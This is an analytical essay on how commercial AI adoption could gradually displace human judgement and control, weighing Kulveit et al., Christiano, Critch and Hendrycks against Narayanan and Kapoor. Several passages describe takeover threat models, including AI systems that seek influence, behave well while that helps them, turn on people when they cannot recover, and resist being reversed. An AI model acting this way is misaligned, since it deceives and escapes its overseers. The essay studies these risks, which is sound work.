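# AI dominance through commercial adoption and the displacement of human judgement

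## What the scenario says and the ideas it needs

The displacement of human judgement through commercial adoption is a scenario in which artificial intelligence (AI) comes to run most of human society through ordinary buying and selling. Companies sell AI tools, firms and governments buy them because they save money or improve results, and over the years the tools make more of the decisions that people used to make. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking it. Human judgement here means deciding what to aim for and what to do when the answer is uncertain or values conflict, and then answering for the result. A system that decides how much risk a pension fund should carry displaces judgement in this sense, while a calculator displaces only arithmetic.

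*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, summarises the whole scenario. It forecasts that AI systems will begin by writing emails and handling administrative work, go on to run projects and supervise departments, and end up managing supply chains too large for any person to follow. Firms that hold back will fall behind their competitors. People will lose the skills they would need to take charge again, and switching the systems off will become as disruptive as switching off a power grid. The paper attributes this to "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. The passage offers little evidence for any single step, so it helps to examine them one at a time.

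### The chain of six links

1. Vendors, the companies that build or sell AI systems, push their tools into firms, government offices and homes.
2. Buyers adopt the tools widely.
3. Use moves from help with tasks to the making of decisions.
4. Human review, in which a person checks a system's output before or after it takes effect, becomes a formality.
5. People and institutions lose the ability to decide without AI.
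6. Nobody can undo the change at a price they would be willing to pay.

Each link can hold or fail independently. Vendors can promote a product that customers don't adopt. A hospital can use AI to write all its letters while its doctors still make every diagnosis. A shop can let AI set all its prices and still employ people who know how to set them. The links can also affect one another out of order. If an office's staff lose the skill to check the AI's work, the office no longer has human review in practice, even if its procedures still require it.

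A firm can use AI heavily without letting it make decisions, though observers easily confuse the two. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats recommending an action and executing it as different responsibilities, because letting an AI act directly removes a chance for someone to review the action first. Users seem to make a similar distinction. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) studied what people want from AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction), and participants judged how much work an agent should do separately from where authority over consequential decisions should stay. These are only preferences, however, and employees whose firm has already bought an agent may not get to act on them.

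### Formal and real authority

The person who signs off on a decision may not be the one who made it. The standard account of this difference is *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Aghion and Tirole. It defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects whose value neither knows at first, and each can put effort into finding out. The subordinate succeeds with probability *e* and proposes the project he likes best. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and then picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate succeeds, her best course is to accept his proposal, because a project she chose without information could turn out much worse. He then has real authority, although she keeps the formal right to overrule him.

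Let *B* be the profit from the superior's favourite project, α the share of that profit she can expect from her subordinate's favourite, and *e* the probability that he finds the answer. If she never investigates, she earns α*eB* on average, so finding the answer herself is worth an extra (1 − α*e*)*B*. She stops investigating once the burden of further effort exceeds the expected gain. If the subordinate finds the answer half the time and his favourite is worth 80 per cent of hers, finding the answer herself is worth 0.6*B*. If he finds it 95 per cent of the time and his favourite is worth 90 per cent of hers, that value falls to about 0.15*B*. A better adviser therefore gives her less reason to check, and her control shrinks even though her rights haven't changed. Overload and urgency also reduce her control, because a superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, and a decision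 that cannot wait leaves no time to investigate.

The superior in the model makes no mistake when she rubber-stamps, because doing so is sensible given what she knows. Review can also fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. An unread proposal does not always mean lost control. Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from the conduct of a superior who could step in but leaves small matters alone and saves her veto for large ones.

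Only one of the model's two main reasons for giving subordinates a free hand carries over to AI. Software doesn't need a free hand to make it work harder, but the argument about information still applies. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, extends that argument to the commercial models that firms use for decision support. A system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still sign off on the decisions. Park also points out that the superior in the 1997 model could change her subordinate's incentives or watch him more closely, whereas the vendor of a commercial model has fixed much of what it will recommend before the buyer uses it. Park compared a model from before and after the training in which its developer instils values such as safety and honesty, and found that the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation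 when the context gave it good reason to. Park calls this arrangement, in which a firm delegates to a system whose limits an outside company sets, "stacked delegation".

### A lending desk

A hypothetical bank can illustrate the whole chain of events. Its small-business desk employs twelve loan officers who read applicants' accounts, visit them and decide whether to lend. A vendor offers the bank a risk score, free for the first year, inside the loan-processing software the bank already pays for. The score predicts defaults a little better than the officers do. Rival banks buy it too, and within three years nearly every lender in the region has one.

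So far the officers still decide. Then the vendor upgrades the product to recommend approval or refusal, with a page of reasons. Later come agents that gather the documents, question the applicant and approve loans below a set amount on their own. After another upgrade, the agents draft the desk's loan policy: which trades to favour, what collateral to ask for, and how much to lend in a town whose main employer has just closed. The software's work now goes beyond forecasting defaults, which can be checked against what later happens. It includes questions such as whether a bank should keep lending in a struggling town, which have no right answer and which somebody must be accountable for deciding.

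The bank's credit committee holds formal authority over the policy throughout. It meets once a month and receives the agents' proposal with two plainly weaker alternatives. Members could ask for something else, but the agents that wrote the proposal hold the evidence the members would need to do so, and the committee approves the proposal. Meanwhile, the bank has stopped hiring junior officers because it has no routine files left for them to learn on. Ten years later, the last people who could assess a borrower from scratch retire. The bank's funding contracts and its reports to the regulator now depend on the agents' forecasts. The directors could vote at any time to return to human lending, but they never will, because the desk would have to close for two years.

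The scenario could have ended much earlier if the bank had bought only the score, or if the committee had sent back a third of the proposals. The bank could also have had officers assess one file in twenty by hand, which would have preserved their skill and shown how often the agents were wrong. Changing vendors would have helped less than it seems, because it would have got the bank a better deal without restoring its judgement.

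### Three strengths of the claim

People who agree that AI is taking over decisions may mean quite different things by it. The claim comes in at least three strengths:

- AI advises on most decisions. People hear the advice, weigh it and sometimes reject it.
- AI decides and people ratify. Formal authority stays with people, and real authority has moved.
- People could not take decisions back if they wished.

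At the bank, these are the officers with their risk score, the committee with its monthly proposal, and the directors with a vote they cannot afford to hold. Evidence for one does not establish the next. Usage figures can provide strong evidence that AI advises on most decisions, but almost none about whether anyone could stop using it.

Ratification is harder to detect, because people may merely ratify a system's output in one workplace and exercise judgement over the same output in another. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) gives the example of an AI that recommends how to divide up work. In one office, staff can question the recommendation and a manager decides whether to adopt it. In another, it becomes the default assignment, and employees must justify any departure. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) proposes a test for research teams that also applies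 elsewhere. Approval is substantive only when the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation in practice. Counting how often reviewers overrule a system is not an adequate substitute, because a committee that approves everything may have stopped reading the recommendations or may be receiving excellent ones.

The claim that people could not take decisions back is about what they are able to do, regardless of who decides today. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines loss of control by what people can no longer do, and points out that they can lose control of a system without any AI gaining it. One of its examples is courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. Whether people can take decisions back depends as much on what they would lose by doing so as on their skill. In an extension of their model, Aghion and Tirole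 let a superior take back a delegated decision at some loss to herself, and she does so only when the stakes exceed that loss. So if the loss grows larger than any stake she will ever face, she keeps the right to intervene but never uses it.

Whether that would be bad is a further question. Carr (2008), in *Eliza's World*, quoted an old warning that bringing computers into human affairs might be an "irreversible commitment". In reply, the writer Kevin Kelly replaced "computer" with "printing" throughout the passage and found that it still held, though he thought printing had left people better off. His reply works well against a worry about dependence itself, but less well against a worry about judgement, because people still decided what to print after the printing press took over copying.

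### Forerunners and "Three AI Futures"

The worry is roughly as old as business computing. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum complained that policy makers had handed their decisions to a technology they did not understand, while keeping the illusion of deciding. In a 1976 book, which *The Limits of Computation* quotes at length, he contrasted judgement with calculation and argued that computers "ought not be given" tasks such as judicial decisions, even where they might get them right. The political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), described a "technological drift" in which people still use and control technology in principle, but many narrow choices add up to results that no one chose.

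A recent version appeared in 2025 in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. Communications of the ACM's *Three AI Futures* considers a merger of humans with superintelligent machines, a utopia of total automation, and a world full of AI agents that provide services. It takes its picture of the utopia from Sohn (2024), in *The Last AI*, a book by a South Korean researcher who used to work for the state-owned Korea Development Bank. Sohn arranges automation in four levels:

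| Level | What AI is in charge of | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Human business roles | AI copilot, AI assistant |
| 2 | Machine business roles | AI agent, AI butler |
| 3 | A whole business | AI chief executive, AI company |
| 4 | Government | AI president, AI bureaucracy, AI congress |

According to the essay, Sohn expects the climb to bring abundant food, energy and services at almost no cost, from companies and governments with no people in them. The publisher's description of the book leaves open whether the top level is a utopia or a prison. The essay calls the utopia unlikely but the route towards it very plausible, with "human subjugation by uncaring machines" as the ending instead. A clerk who sees that a rule makes no sense in a particular case can bend it, but according to the essay, a machine cannot care enough to do so.

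The essay's evidence is uneven. At the level of assistants it cites Clippy, the office helper that Microsoft withdrew because users found it annoying and often wrong, so the chain broke at adoption. At higher levels it describes workflow software that refuses anyone who does not fit its rules, customer-service robots that allow no exceptions, and statutes that run to thousands of pages because legislators try to specify every contingency. These examples, familiar to most readers, are of rigid procedure, much of it older than modern AI, and they show people badly served more than people unable to decide. The essay then predicts that AI systems in control of large organisations will set their own goals and cut off people who do not comply, but it does not explain how rigid procedure would lead to this.

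The essay also expresses doubt that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can develop general human-level ability, and it leaves open whether office workers will find AI assistants useful. Those doubts predate the advances of 2026 and are a poor guide to what current systems can do, but the fear does not depend on them. Better systems would avoid some of the stupid mistakes that make people hate automated service, which would also remove one of the best reasons for keeping a person in charge.

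### Hostile takeover and job loss

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes active from passive loss of control, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) repeats the distinction. In active loss of control, the better-known kind, AI systems behave in ways that get around or oppose human oversight. Loss of control is passive when people delegate important decisions because of competition and trust, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. The commercial scenario is entirely passive, which makes it hard for the people in it to notice that they are losing control. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) says that students who use AI because their classmates do, and companies that rush to keep up with rivals, feel pressure to delegate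 but don't feel that they are losing control.

The commercial scenario is slow, but it need not end in catastrophe, and the resulting society might be rich and orderly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event triggers a collapse. The commercial scenario is closer to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small replacements by AI. This passive loss of control could still make an active takeover easier, since an AI system that turned hostile would have less to seize in a society that had already handed it most decisions.

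Job loss is separate from the displacement of human judgement, and the two can move in opposite directions. According to figures in the *International AI Safety Report*, 27 per cent of firms that used AI had replaced some of their workers' tasks, but only 5 per cent reported any change in employment, and more than half of those changes were increases. The figures are from 2024 or earlier. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the 2026 edition still found no significant effect on overall employment but noted possible harm to junior workers in exposed occupations such as software engineering. The invented bank could keep all twelve officers, give them more time with customers and have them sign whatever the agents propose. It could also dismiss ten and have the other two read every difficult file and decide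 for themselves.

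## The case that competition will push human judgement out

The fullest argument that competition will displace human judgement is *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues published in January 2025. They argue that people could permanently lose influence even if every AI system does what its users ask, and they think this could end in human extinction. They use "alignment" broadly, to mean how well any system, whether a chatbot or a government, satisfies what people want.

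### The six claims

1. Large systems such as governments and markets shape the future, and at present they mostly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways. They do it deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and they do it without trying, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the results may drift away from what they want.
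4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all become badly misaligned, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The first claim is only that something currently keeps institutions roughly in line with what people want. Kulveit and his colleagues do not say that these institutions are just. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with their conclusion but thinks even this claim is generous. He thinks institutions often serve people terribly, and that people put up with it because modern economies produce enough surplus to waste.

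### Why institutions serve people

The argument depends most on the second claim. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook it because no society has ever had to do without human labour.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), and around 60 per cent of GDP has gone to workers for more than a century. The economy therefore consists largely of people making things for other people. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply a coffee drinker because they want wages, even if they don't care about her, and she can pay for the coffee because somebody wants her work too. If AI did most of the work, she would stop earning wages, and unless someone shared out the profits, firms would have less reason to make what she likes. Her other forms of pressure would also weaken, since strikes achieve little when employers can replace the strikers with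 software.

States also need people, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wants skilled workers has to build schools, and one that wants willing soldiers may have to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and his colleagues expect AI to weaken each of these constraints, because taxes would come from AI profits and automated police would not refuse orders. Their closest existing example is the rentier state, a country whose government gets its money from oil or similar sources and so depends less on its citizens' consent.

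The paper's account of culture borrows from evolutionary theory. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and until now they have spread only through human minds. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful a belief can become. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read. The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot encountered in 2023. Users posted their conversations, newspapers reported them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A model from another company would then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, though, and people did most of the spreading.

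On this account, earlier machines did not raise this problem, because they took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sum to do, but AI can increasingly both choose the sum and do it.

### Four incentives to adopt

Kulveit and colleagues name four forces that would push an economy towards AI.

Competition puts the most direct pressure on human judgement. Those who make this case expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, so that a company which insists on strict human oversight falls behind one that gives up control. This prediction holds only if oversight costs a firm more than it saves. That depends on the cost of verification, meaning the time and money a person needs to check an AI's work, which economists have begun to model. *Who's in Charge?* (2026),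 a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents working alone. That stage may be long, and a person with good judgement could still be worth paying for while it lasts.

AI also scales in a way that people do not. A bank needs years to train a loan officer, but it can run another copy of a lending agent for the price of the computing. The copies work all night in every branch, and the vendor can update them all at once. Investors therefore have reason to prefer firms that run on AI. But copying an agent also copies its priorities and mistakes, so a single judgement could replace a wide range of local ones without anyone having compared them.

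The third incentive comes from gaps in governance. An employer has to pay minimum wages and social contributions and follow safety rules, while an AI system brings few such costs. The paper describes AI as operating in a "regulatory vacuum". This overstates the case, because a bank that lends through software still has to obey lending law. The narrower point about labour costs is stronger, because governments tax wages heavily and a firm that replaces an employee with software stops paying that tax.

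The last incentive is what the paper calls anticipatory disinvestment, in which people and firms stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over. A student who thinks AI will soon handle tax law studies something else, and her would-be employer spends its training budget on software. Ten years later there are too few tax lawyers, and firms need the AI whether or not it turned out to be good. Unlike deskilling, in which people lose an ability because they no longer practise it, disinvestment results from expectations, so it can begin before the machines are useful.

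Governments are under pressure to adopt AI because they fear falling behind rival states and want cheaper administration, and some would like officials who cannot take bribes or build a following. In private life, most people can get more patience and affection from an AI companion than from one another, and as more of social life passes through AI, those who avoid it miss more.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

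The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or even grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a society that looks wealthy.

Some invented figures show how people can grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose their income grows by 2 per cent a year while the whole economy grows by 10 per cent, because machines increasingly produce for other machines. After thirty years people are about 1.8 times as rich, but their share of the economy has fallen to roughly a tenth of what it was. This is relative disempowerment, though most people living through it would probably call it prosperity. Now suppose the price of land has kept pace with the whole economy. The same incomes buy only about a tenth as much land as before, and food and housing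 become expensive for anyone who does not already own land. Kulveit and colleagues think entertainment and other things AI can produce cheaply could stay plentiful even then.

They compare relative cultural disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal in the states around them. Under relative political disempowerment, elections would continue, and crime and petty corruption might fall, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says. A review board could still investigate a decision, but might need another AI to explain the decision. Under absolute political disempowerment, the state would treat its citizens as a nuisance to manage, and they could not follow its laws without a machine's help.

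The relative form is enough to displace human judgement, because under it people no longer decide where society is going. The absolute form follows only if AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy and no government stops them.

### How the losses spread

Courts and regulators restrain companies, voters restrain governments, and public opinion affects both. But Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a healthy institution would correct a failing one.

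Institutions can influence one another just as effectively for harm as for good. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. A firm that profits from replacing people with AI can likewise spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules, and earn more.

A remedy in one area can also shift the danger to another. If AI takes most jobs, a government can tax the profits and pay everyone an income. This gives the state new power over citizens, who depend on it for money but no longer fund it through taxes on their work. Letting the government protect culture from harmful AI content similarly gives officials power over what citizens read. Strengthening democracy instead would leave the state more exposed to any influence AI has had on public opinion.

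The third reason is that companies, ministries and private individuals all have the same incentive to rely more on AI. Their failures are therefore likely to coincide, even if nobody plans it.

The paper does not say where the spiral would start. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that it starts with culture, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. As evidence, it points to social media recommendation algorithms, which it says have already radicalised politics and shifted election results. However, it cites a 2014 book chapter, which is too old to be evidence about most of the elections that people argue about. The commercial scenario starts with the economy, and the mechanism works from either starting point.

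### Where the argument came from

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano set out an early version of this argument, starting from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but trial and error cannot be used to help Bob work out whether he should vote for her, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Machine learning makes easily measured goals much easier to achieve and helps less with the others. Christiano expects that, over time, society will steer by whatever it can measure. He expects police forces to reduce the number of complaints, eventually by suppressing them, and companies to raise profits by manipulating their customers.

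This explains why judgement in particular might be displaced. Deciding what to aim for is hard to score, so a system trained on scores cannot learn it directly, and an organisation that rewards scores will not notice its loss. Christiano also describes a more violent outcome, in which some AI systems learn to seek influence for its own sake, behave well while doing so helps them, and stop when a war or a serious cyberattack leaves people unable to recover. In both cases, he assumes that researchers fail to build AI that tries to do what its users intend. Kulveit and his colleagues do not assume this, so their claim is stronger and harder to defend.

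In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano gave two reasons why people might be unable to undo the change. By then, he said, they would have no other way of running things, and the AI systems doing nearly all the world's work would not want them to go back. Only the second reason requires AI systems to have aims of their own. The hypothetical bank is stuck for the first reason alone, because its directors cannot afford to close the lending desk for two years.

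The AI researcher Andrew Critch moved attention from the machines to the competition between their owners. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells a story about a "production web". Software companies sell an assistant that recommends business decisions. Managers find that the assistant can direct their staff without them, and firms that do not use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another because they close deals faster, and they eventually supply one another with materials, machines and software upgrades. Their workers leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become so cheap that no court can find a harmed consumer. The boards no longer understand whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content, and by the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies' facilities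 are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies eventually use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch then retells the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks automating themselves to keep up, and it ends the same way each time. He calls such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that keeps its direction whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives even if one person wanders off and another takes the lead. Correcting a single company or AI system would therefore not help much, and people would have to change the terms of competition. However, Critch wrote the same competitive pressure into every version, so the shared ending illustrates robustness but does not test it. He also cites policy research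 which found that industries have sometimes raced towards higher safety standards.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how competitive pressure could work even if nobody responded to it. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise the paper, evolutionary pressure tends to favour selfish species, future AIs are likely to be among them, and human extinction may follow. Selection can work without any manager changing her mind, because firms or systems that grow faster come to make up more of the total. The speed depends on the size of their advantage. Suppose half of an industry keeps human review and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other half drops it and grows by 5 per cent. After fifty years, the firms with review still hold about 28 per cent of the market. If their rivals grew by 13 per cent instead, the firms with review would hold 14 per cent after twenty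 years. Selection alone would therefore leave decades to respond, unless the advantage is large or managers quickly copy the faster-growing firms.

Krook (2025) applied the idea to personal autonomy. According to Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, Krook expects a "slow and irrevocable decline" that reaches a tipping point, after which AI systems organise society and people leave the decisions to them without protest. Krook's people never ask for control back, unlike those in Critch's story, who eventually want it but cannot get it. Jedlička objects that scenarios of this kind include only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out resistance.

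### Would people notice?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a society losing control of its future would not necessarily notice and agree to stop. Their main reason is that losses in one area spread to others. People would need the help of governments and public opinion to defend their economic position, and the firms that gain from AI would be trying to influence both. Competition between states makes stopping harder, because a country that gives up some of the benefits of AI to keep its people in charge may end up with less influence in the world than countries that do not.

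The warning signs might also come late. In a simplified model that the paper adapts from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and then collapse before automation is complete, so workers would get good news until shortly before the collapse. Christiano similarly argues that there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really will be getting richer and well-informed observers will honestly disagree. Mowshowitz adds that anyone who doubts that countries could agree to pause AI development should doubt even more that they could agree to limit AI use, since use involves every firm and household.

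These replies give good reasons to expect a slow and divided response, but they do not show that it would fail. Although the tobacco industry delayed regulation for decades, many countries eventually taxed cigarettes heavily, restricted advertising and banned smoking indoors, so the paper's own example ends in a late correction. The comparison is too optimistic in one respect, because an agency that relies on AI to judge whether it relies too much on AI is in a worse position than the health ministries, which could judge the harm of smoking for themselves.

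### Deduction, analogy and evidence

The six claims differ in how much support they have.

| Claim | Kind of support | What it rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Institutions mostly serve people | Empirical | Everyday experience of markets and public services |
| 2. They do so partly because they need people | Empirical, but open to dispute | The history of schooling, taxation and political rights |
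| 3. Less need brings less influence | Deduction and analogy | Claim 2, with oil-rich states as the parallel |
| 4. AI will chase bad incentives harder | Extrapolation | Content that companies already tune to be addictive |
| 5. Losses spread between institutions | Historical cases | Lobbying, propaganda and discriminatory laws |
| 6. People end up powerless | Deduction | Claims 3 to 5, with no precedent |

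The third claim follows easily for the influence people have without trying. A government that obeys its citizens only because it needs their work will stop when it no longer needs them. The claim follows less clearly for influence people exert on purpose. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies they vote in large numbers and successfully defend their pensions. But they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, so their example may not hold once people no longer work. The evidence from oil states is also mixed. Oil money has helped many rulers ignore their citizens, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions people build while they are still needed can outlast the need, at least for some decades and in a country whose officials and soldiers are still human.

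The sixth claim is the most far-reaching and has the least support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* breaks the route to permanent disempowerment into stages: people transfer authority to AI, lose meaningful control over their future, and then lose every realistic means of regaining it. Each stage needs its own argument, because people who have delegated a great deal may still be able to replace the system or rewrite the rules. Kulveit and his colleagues argue at length for the transfer and the loss of control, but they say less about why no later generation could recover. Their main suggestion is that a state with advanced AI could foresee protests and shut them down.

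*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to put dates on the process by simulating a government that keeps diverting its experts from long-term problems to visible crises. In the simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These figures follow from the model's equations and cannot serve as a forecast, because Sahoo did not fit the model to data from real institutions.

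The economist Tyler Cowen called the argument one of the smarter ones he had seen but remained unconvinced. He asked when humans had ever been in control, and he doubted that AI systems in rival countries would collude against them. Mowshowitz replied that ordinary competition is enough without collusion, and that people have collectively steered events because every system needed their cooperation. Cowen's reaction also led Mowshowitz to state a premise he thought the paper had left out, that owners will increasingly let their AI systems act on their own because systems that wait for instructions lose to those that don't. Without that premise, human owners might keep control of very capable machines, and the dispute would be about whom AI is aligned to.

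Readers who discussed the paper on an online forum made a related complaint, that its scenarios lack concrete detail. One asked for a story, even a caricature, in which each step looks plausible and power ends up with AI systems rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. This reader asked why, if people were going hungry while the economy built ever more machines, no politician would win an election by promising to feed them. One co-author offered a sketch in the same discussion, but in reply to another reader, who doubted that the failure could happen if each AI system did what its designers intended. In the sketch, a government starts to use an AI system slightly more capable than people, and rival factions fight over its instructions. The system ends up with a muddled set of goals that favours the growth of one power structure, and everyone else permanently loses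 influence. The sketch explains how most people could lose, but leaves open whether some would still be in charge. Critch's production web has more steps, but it also gives little detail about the point at which a board that still owns the company can no longer switch off its software.

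## The case that human judgement will keep its place

People who expect AI to displace human judgement assume that it can spread quickly, that it can take over decisions as well as tasks, and that people will let this happen. Critics have disputed each assumption, and their arguments do not depend on one another.

### Slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the assumption about speed in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still have enormous effects. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species and that earlier technologies can't help anyone understand it.

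The essay separates four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as a code editor with built-in AI. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of that use through the economy as organisations rearrange their work around it. A new model can appear suddenly, but each later stage has its own limit on how fast it can proceed.

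Products take longest to develop where mistakes have serious consequences. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself to play chess at a superhuman level in a few hours, because it could lose games without consequence. Self-driving cars improved in a similar way, as better software allowed more driving and more driving supplied better data, but this took over two decades because developers could expand the driving only as far as safety allowed at each stage. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each workplace, and firms that guard their data will not share what it learns.

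Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the history of electrification for their argument about adoption. Electric power had still done little to raise measured productivity nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned whole buildings around the production line, changed how they hired and trained people, and gave workers more autonomy.

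The essay also gives a reason to distrust test scores as a guide to judgement. The AI model GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but an exam has to ask questions whose answers someone can mark. Preparing a legal filing is much harder to mark than sorting legal requests by subject, because good lawyers disagree about strategy. Automating that kind of work would change the profession most.

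Slow adoption alone would not preserve human judgement. Electricity transformed factories even though it took decades, and the commercial scenario could take just as long. The argument therefore also has to explain who is in control once AI has spread.

### Control without approving every decision

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capabilities from its power to change the world. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, but they think people can still prevent highly capable systems from gaining dangerous power. They put less trust in training such systems to behave well once they have that power.

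They do not defend human review of every decision. They write that requiring a person to approve each AI action removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person ends up approving actions without checking them or the firm loses to a less careful rival. They agree with Kulveit and his colleagues on this point but, unlike them, consider approval only one kind of control, and an extreme one.

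The invented bank could control its agents in other ways. They would lend only up to a fixed amount, see only the records they need, and send unusual applications to an officer. Lending would stop automatically if defaults passed a set level. Auditors would examine a sample of loans every quarter, and the bank could cancel any loan within a week. People would decide what the system is for and when it must stop, without approving each loan. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will be of this kind, along with specifying exactly what an AI system should do, which is already a large part of outsourcing a software project. They compare the change to industrialisation, when factory work shifted from manual labour towards running and monitoring machines.

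They expect market forces to bring most of this about, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They cite self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, led the industry on safety. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. As a counterexample, they cite TikTok, which put pressure on other social media companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms. Neither the market nor regulators did much to stop those companies, partly because the harm was hard to trace to a product.

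The loss of judgement looks more like the social media case. The manufacturer of a crashed car is easy to identify, but nobody could say when the bank's credit committee stopped thinking for itself. Narayanan has also become less confident that incentives will lead to good outcomes. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that too much AI research aims to replace people and too little aims to help them, partly because of economic incentives. They think researchers and firms could change course, but if they are right about the incentives, the market may not bring about that change on its own.

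### The argument in 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI has advanced quickly since their essay appeared. In a May 2026 post with three colleagues, they described mounting evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace for society, and they add that institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. They also see a widening gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks. When they had agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

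Software engineering has become the main test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In 2025 they named the adoption rate of new AI applications as a key figure to watch, and said they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks. A year later, in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) described adoption among programmers as exceptionally rapid, but argued that it had not caused mass layoffs, even though the profession has few regulatory barriers. They explain this with a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI shrinks the middle layer, writing the code, but they argue that better models alone will not automate deciding what to build or putting it into use.

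This argument differs from the one about speed. In software, the limits on speed have mostly disappeared, so the claim that human judgement will keep its place now depends on the top layer of the sandwich. The employment figures don't show whether that claim is true, because engineers can stay employed after they stop making the decisions.

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. This rapid rise is harder to reconcile with a lasting place for human judgement, although an AI developer faces few of the obstacles that a hospital or a bank does. Narayanan responded that handing over tasks is a long way from automating a whole process. He expects AI to take any work that people can specify as a task and leave them the work between those tasks,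 which is hard to define but still essential. He thinks this human bottleneck is good because it gives people enough points of contact to stay in control.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He thinks control could break down if that loop were fully closed, with no people in it, and he would like regulators to concentrate on that possibility.

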